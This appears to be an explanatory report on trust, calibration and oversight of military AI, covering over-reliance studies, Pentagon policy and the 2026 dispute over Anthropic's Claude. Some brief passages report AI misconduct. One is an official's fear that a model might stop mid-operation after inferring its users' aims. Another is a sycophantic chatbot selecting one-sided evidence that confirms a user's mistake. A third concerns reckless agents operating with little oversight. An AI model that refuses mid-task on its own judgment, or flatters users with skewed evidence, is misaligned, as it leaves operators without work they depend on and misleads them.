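If every detection in Simpson's test had the same 90 percent confidence, the predictions form a single group and the calibration error is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65, where a perfect score is 0. If 90 percent was only the average confidence, the error is at least 0.65, because splitting the predictions into groups cannot bring the error below the overall gap between accuracy and confidence.

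A low calibration error alone does not make a confidence score useful. A model that reports 25 percent confidence in every detection and is right a quarter of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't help the operator choose which detections to check. The measure also applies only to the data that engineers tested. The missile program might have scored well on oblique views of single missiles, but that test would not have measured its calibration on views from above.

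An operator who relies on a misreported score cannot have calibrated trust. If a reported 90 percent always meant 25 percent, operators could learn to correct for it. But a brittle model's score can be accurate in some conditions and far off in others, and the display doesn't show which applies. Operators can avoid this problem by checking each detection against other evidence, such as a second sensor, but then their trust rests on that evidence and the score is at best useless. Simpson blamed the training data for the program being "confidently wrong" and did not think the Air Force should give up on using AI to find targets.

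### People who stop checking

A language model's answer may change how hard the user thinks. Tucker argued in Defense One in March 2026 that commercial AI tools might weaken the military's ability to tell fact from fiction, and that the debate over autonomous weapons was drawing attention away from this deeper danger. That judgement is his own. Admiral Pierre Vandier of NATO told him more cautiously that officers need to be able to critique what AI shows them. Tucker cited three pieces of research, some of which fit his argument better than others.

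*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the Wharton School, is the strongest study. It reports three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short rationale.

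In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0 percent right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5 percent when it was set to answer wrongly. Those who consulted it accepted 92.7 percent of its correct answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. They were more confident than people working alone (77 percent versus 65), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny.

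The same calculation applies here as in chess. Participants overruled about 20 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers and 7 percent of its right ones. Even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one, overruling it would have improved accuracy only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 27 percent of the time.

The experiments do not support Tucker's claims that people in the study spent "less and less time" checking results and relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Each participant took part in a single session, which Shaw and Nave call a snapshot, so there is no trend over time. Before participants chose, no one told them which answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which recorded confidence for each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so they seem not to have known when it was wrong.

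The Princeton study concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants guessed a rule, rated their confidence and received another set of numbers from a chatbot before guessing again.

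Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" and the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12. The example fits the guess and the true rule, but because far fewer sets fit the guess, it is a much likelier draw if the guess is right. A perfectly rational person who believes the chatbot chose the example independently will therefore become surer of the wrong rule. In Bayes' rule,

P(rule | example) ∝ P(example | rule) × P(rule)

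the trouble lies in the first term on the right, because the chatbot chose the example to suit the guess. An example such as 2, 8, 14 would have exposed the mistake.

Only 5.9 percent of the people who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, and the group's average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those who got random sets of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. Most of this second group also failed, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers. The difference is large, but the comparison was exploratory, and more people in the random group dropped out before giving a final rating.

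The results point more to the chatbot's choice of examples than to the way it speaks to users, which Tucker blamed. When the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and flattering, but not how to choose its examples, 11.8 percent of people found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. An analyst who asked such a tool for evidence about a suspected missile site could get a polite and accurate but one-sided selection.

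To support his claim that language models make people think alike, Tucker cited "an Air Force Research Laboratory paper" in the journal *Cell*. The paper is *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026). Its three authors work at the University of Southern California, and it appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a different journal from the same publisher. Grimmett calls it an opinion paper in the university's announcement, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*.

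Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani's paper reviews other people's studies and reports no new experiment. In some of those studies, texts polished by a language model became more alike, and it became harder to infer the writer's politics, personality or age. This supports what Morteza Dehghani told Tucker about losing signals of who wrote a text. His other warning, that the models can discourage experienced analysts from following a gut feeling, is a hypothesis the paper does not test on analysts. The 2025 preprint acknowledged that studies of long-term effects were lacking. The published version adds that some standardisation can help people coordinate, which is why armed forces use fixed formats for many reports.

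### From volunteers to military staff

None of this research tested soldiers. The Wharton and Princeton participants were volunteers who solved short puzzles for small payments and lost almost nothing if they were wrong. Military staff have training, colleagues who review their work and much stronger reasons to be right, but their tasks are also harder to check than these puzzles. The experiments make it plausible that staff will accept wrong answers from a language model, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

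Evidence from professionals would be more persuasive. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study which reported that repeatedly relying on AI during colonoscopies can make doctors perform worse without it. That study is closer to Tucker's claim about lost skills than any of the three he cited, although it was observational and concerned a different kind of AI.

Time pressure is the easiest condition to compare between the experiments and combat. In the second Wharton experiment, when the chatbot was wrong, its regular users got 20.4 percent of puzzles right with unlimited time but 12.1 percent with 30 seconds. A former senior military official told Tucker that about two weeks into a conflict, commanders start demanding new targets faster. CSET cites research showing that people tend to overtrust machines under stress.

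AI can add to the pressure by producing more than people can check. In a 2025 Air Force exercise, software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans for matching weapons to a target, while human teams took 16 minutes to produce three. Not all of the ten would have worked, according to The War Zone. Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that chooses an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. Someone who knows the weapons can catch that mistake, but needs time to check each plan.

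Tucker found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was trying to keep its users sharp. He based this on one unnamed former official, who said that "maybe that hasn't been put in place". The third Wharton experiment suggests that rewards and feedback might help. Participants who earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right, rejected 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 percent in the control group. Because the experiment combined the two, it can't show which mattered more. The armed forces can supply the motivation, but immediate feedback is much harder to arrange. An officer who approves a target may wait days for a damage assessment, and may never learn who was in the building.

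## Whether understanding and trust are conditions for putting AI into service

If users often fail to catch a machine's mistakes, the armed forces could refuse to field it until the people who depend on it understand it. The Pentagon's rule on this dates from February 2020, when it adopted five principles for the ethical use of AI. The principles require less than DARPA hoped to achieve with XAI, and since January 2026 the department's leaders have given speed much higher priority.

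### What the 2020 principles ask for

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, spent 15 months drafting the Department of Defense's AI ethics principles. According to the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, in combat and elsewhere.

The principle that deals with understanding, "traceable", requires that "relevant personnel" have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes and operational methods". It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and design documents. A deep network that gives no reasons for its outputs could meet these requirements if its users know what data went into it and where testers have seen it fail. For instance, operators of the Air Force's experimental missile finder would have had good reason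 to doubt its 90 percent confidence if they had known that it learned from oblique views of single missiles, even without an explanation of any particular detection.

An engineer, a test official and a pilot need to understand different things about the same system, and the word "appropriate" in the principle could cover anything from a week's course to a page of warnings. Anyone who wanted to fail a system on this principle would first have to decide who needs to know what.

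The "reliable" principle is closer to a test that a system can fail. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses throughout the system's life. "Governable" requires that people can switch a system off if it misbehaves. None of the five principles mentions trust, so a system could satisfy them all even if its operators refused to use it or accepted all of its output.

### The argument over opaque systems

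Some researchers want the armed forces to require a better understanding of AI before putting it into service. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, draw on their work for the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre. One technique they use to plan military missions is Bayesian optimisation, in which software tries a setting, measures how well it performs and uses the result to choose the next one. The method usually assumes that a small change in the input makes a small change in the outcome, which is often untrue in war. Moving a drone's route by 100 metres may hardly affect the risk, or it may carry the drone over a ridge and into view of a radar. Planners who don't know about this assumption can't tell when to distrust the software's plan.

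Lindelauf and Meerveld argue that companies have little reason to make their methods transparent. A company may decide not to, or may do so but keep the methods secret from customers to protect its advantage. Lindelauf and Meerveld suggest contracts that keep a system closed to the general market but let trusted government partners open and audit it.

That would deal with secrecy, but much of modern AI's opacity comes from its complexity, which a contract can't remove. Lindelauf and Meerveld acknowledge that explainability often degrades when the data change, even in fairly narrow tasks such as recognising objects. This concession is awkward because operators most need help when conditions change. They treat the type and amount of explanation a commander needs as a question for research, and don't propose a blanket rule. Their firmest recommendation is that armed forces employ enough people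 who understand AI to judge what companies sell them.

At a conference in December 2025, Joe Chapa, the Air Force's director of innovation, argued against requiring full explainability. He said researchers had built tools to explain AI, but the tools had not kept up with the growing complexity of generative models. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported him as saying that a strict requirement would rule out every generative AI tool from roughly the past five years.

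Chapa would build trust through leadership, culture and risk management. He said innovation officials advance their careers by moving fast, while cybersecurity officials advance theirs by preventing failure, and that this conflict had repeatedly delayed generative AI in the Air Force. He wanted senior leaders to accept more risk, take steps to reduce it and answer for the result. He also wanted people to stop hiding their use of chatbots. He said "trust between the people" is what matters, rather than trust in the systems.

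His objection is sound against a demand for full explainability, but neither the 2020 principles nor the Dutch researchers demand that. It also shows only that a strict rule would have serious drawbacks. Someone who favours the rule can reply that a tool nobody can check should not be used for some jobs, however useful it is in others. A leader who accepts a risk also has to know roughly how large it is, and a general who approves a model can't know that if nobody has measured how often it invents a unit's location.

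His point about culture has some merit, though. A commander who knows that a chatbot drafted part of an intelligence summary can ask someone to check that part again. But the analyst who vouches for the summary may not have checked it, as the experiments on people's reliance on chatbots suggest.

The results of DARPA's own program also count against simply requiring AI systems to provide explanations. Explanations helped some people on hard tasks but did not help the fraud analysts in the later Feedzai test. A contractor could meet such a requirement with software that gives fluent reasons for everything but leaves users no better at spotting errors. A requirement that users show they can tell good outputs from bad ones would be harder to meet with such software, and it would also allow an opaque system whose users had learned its limits by other means.

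### What the January 2026 strategy left out

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent his department's leaders a six-page AI strategy that committed the department to becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The administration now calls the Defense Department the Department of War. Hegseth wanted users to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and named "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove blockers. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

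The strategy does not discuss explainability or operators' trust, and it neither mentions nor rescinds the 2020 principles. The phrase "interpretable results" appears once, in a one-line description of Project Grant, which is meant to make deterrence more dynamic. The phrase seems to refer to the effects of pressure on an adversary, since the sentence is about deterrence and does not mention how a model reaches an answer.

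The requirement for understanding survived because Hegseth's memo did not address it, but it is weakly protected. Hegseth told the department's digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The principles are the department's own policy, so the new board may be able to waive the procedures based on them.

The choice of measurements may matter more than the missing words. The Department of War will track how fast it deploys models, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and it will base future funding largely on use and effect. Usage is a poor measure of whether a tool deserves trust, because people will also make heavy use of a tool they believe too readily. Mission effect could expose a bad tool, but only if someone traces a failed mission back to the tool's wrong answer. Hegseth also called for continuous experiments in the field, with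 feedback from operators within days. These could teach users a lot about where a system fails, if somebody records the failures.

In Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), Tucker wrote that the memo "omits any mention of ethical use of AI" and called the principles "conspicuously absent". Both statements are accurate, but his headline goes further than the memo, which left the principles formally in place.

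Tucker was most concerned about a clause allowing "any lawful use", which AI contracts must include within 180 days. He read it as holding AI only to the law that governs all force, instead of a higher standard of "meaningful human control". Because Hegseth did not rescind that standard, Tucker expected commanders to interpret it differently or ignore it. The worry is reasonable, but the phrase isn't in the 2020 principles, which require "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Tucker also counted "responsible AI" among the blockers that Hegseth wanted removed, but the memo covers it in a separate section, directed against ideological "tuning" and companies' limits on military use. He named the undersecretary for research as the official who would write the clause, but Hegseth gave that job to the undersecretary for acquisition.

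A month later the research undersecretary, Emil Michael, said the principles still applied. In Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026), Tucker quoted him as reasoning that in a hierarchical department, when the secretary has approved a set of policies, "people follow them. So that's not an issue." But Hegseth's memo is also an approved policy, and a more recent one. An official who has to choose between thorough testing and a 30-day deadline can choose the deadline and still be following policy.

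Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that by October, however, officials were telling Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects the office surveyed included systems for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, where an error could contribute to a mistaken strike. The officials' admission is better evidence than Michael's assurance, because they had no obvious reason to admit to lapses that hadn't happened.

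### Anthropic and the uses nobody had validated

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 was mostly about who sets limits on a model, but it also exposed a practical gap in the rule that AI should have well-defined, tested uses.

In the summer of 2025 the department signed contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI "without a lot of specificity", according to Michael. Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, and its model Claude became the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. By February 2026 the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to use it for either purpose.

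Both sides based their arguments on AI's unpredictability. Tucker's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) reports Michael's fear that Claude might work out mid-mission what its users were doing and stop. Anthropic's executives replied that they set limits because they could not guarantee safe performance where the model might kill without meaningful human supervision. Amodei also said publicly that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

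Michael had a point, because a refusal in the middle of an operation is a failure like any other, and planners need to know when to expect it. But removing the company's limits would not make the model dependable at the tasks those limits covered. Lawyers can establish that the armed forces may lawfully use a chatbot to rank targets, but only testing can show whether it ranks them well.

An Anthropic official told Tucker that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The company also feared that people would rely on Claude's output without the training to evaluate it. Defense One reported that Anthropic had no way of knowing how the armed forces used its products, and learned only afterwards that they had used them to help plan the 3 January raid on Venezuela. The official was unnamed and the company had an interest in appearing careful, but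 the admission also reflects poorly on a firm that sells to the military.

The department did not have a full picture either. Tucker wrote that it was reportedly asking its commands how much they used Claude. The company knew how it had tested the model but not what the military did with it. The commands knew their own uses of it, but a former senior official told Tucker that using the tools was "almost becoming a journey of discovery for the government". Testing a system within its defined uses requires both kinds of knowledge.

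On 27 February President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The strikes on Iran began the next day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Anthropic official said the company had not validated Claude for producing target lists. The Pentagon may have done its own validation, and the number of targets alone doesn't show how many were wrong.

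People could check a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, if enough of them shared the work. At ten minutes per target, the list would take about 167 hours to review, so seven reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up. At an hour per target, the work would require about 42 reviewers. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would require more than 200 reviewers at an hour per target. Whether people really examine what the software proposes therefore depends heavily on how many reviewers a command assigns and how much time it gives them.

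### Testing a model that changes every month

People familiar with the dispute told Tucker that to replace Claude, operators would have to rearrange the data they feed into the models and confirm that each replacement worked as the military expected. Estimates of the delay ranged from three months to more than a year, although much of that time would be spent moving between companies' computing systems.

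The 30-day target means such checks must be done continually. Kane and Chaudhry explain that officials could test the Pentagon's older AI systems once, because each did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier AI to its most secret networks from one to eight, but Kane and Chaudhry found no matching growth in the staff, facilities or legal capacity for evaluating the models.

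Some arithmetic gives an idea of the work. Suppose that a model makes errors in a share p of cases, and testers want to know that share to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence. The number of independent test cases they need is about

n ≈ 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

For a model that errs 10 percent of the time and a margin of three percentage points, this comes to 384 cases. Eight suppliers and ten military uses would require roughly 31,000 cases, and testers would have to repeat some of them after every update. Computers can run that many tests quickly when the right answers are known. But someone first has to establish the answer to a question such as whether a building is a command post, and results from one region may be a poor guide to performance in another.

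Skipping the work could defeat the strategy's purpose. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then bypass it. They also warn that operators may defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Both problems could occur in one unit, if its members accept whatever the model produces until it makes a bad mistake and then stop using it.

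On reliability, they cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do much better, and military users can let a model look things up in documents. The width of the range is more useful than either end, because it shows that a user who knows only that a tool is a "frontier model" knows very little about how often it will be wrong.

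The government has since restored part of the condition on paper. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 made assurance one of its four pillars, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with law and policy. The list does not include understanding, though the 2020 principles would still apply as policy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum required new models to be deployed within a month but gave no office responsibility for assurance and directed no money to it. They also report that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the strategy's priority projects.

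The Pentagon has not always been as hasty in practice as in its policy. Later in 2026 Tucker reported that it had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after what the summary on his Nextgov author page calls "months of security testing". But security testing checks whether an outsider can break in or data can leak out, so a model can pass and still give an analyst a confident wrong answer.

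### Permission to act

Understanding and trust matter more with AI agents, because an agent may act before anyone has read its reasons. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that experts at a September 2026 conference said the military must work out how to fight enemy agents that are fast and reckless and may operate with less oversight. In the report's headline, an expert says that the Air Force "must build trust in AI".

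Put that way, it is the service's job to produce trust in its people. DARPA's original plan made trust depend on whether a system let users see when it would fail. Tucker's article of 20 September likewise presents doctrine, training and permissions as ways to get people "comfortable" with agents, which helps only if those people trust the agents less than they should.

Of those measures, permissions depend least on whether people understand or trust the AI. For instance, the Air Force could let an agent draft orders for a refuelling mission but require a person to send them. An airman who trusted the agent too much could still approve a bad order, but the agent could not issue one alone. Whoever sets the permissions still needs a record of how often the agent gets each step wrong, in order to decide which steps are safe to hand over.
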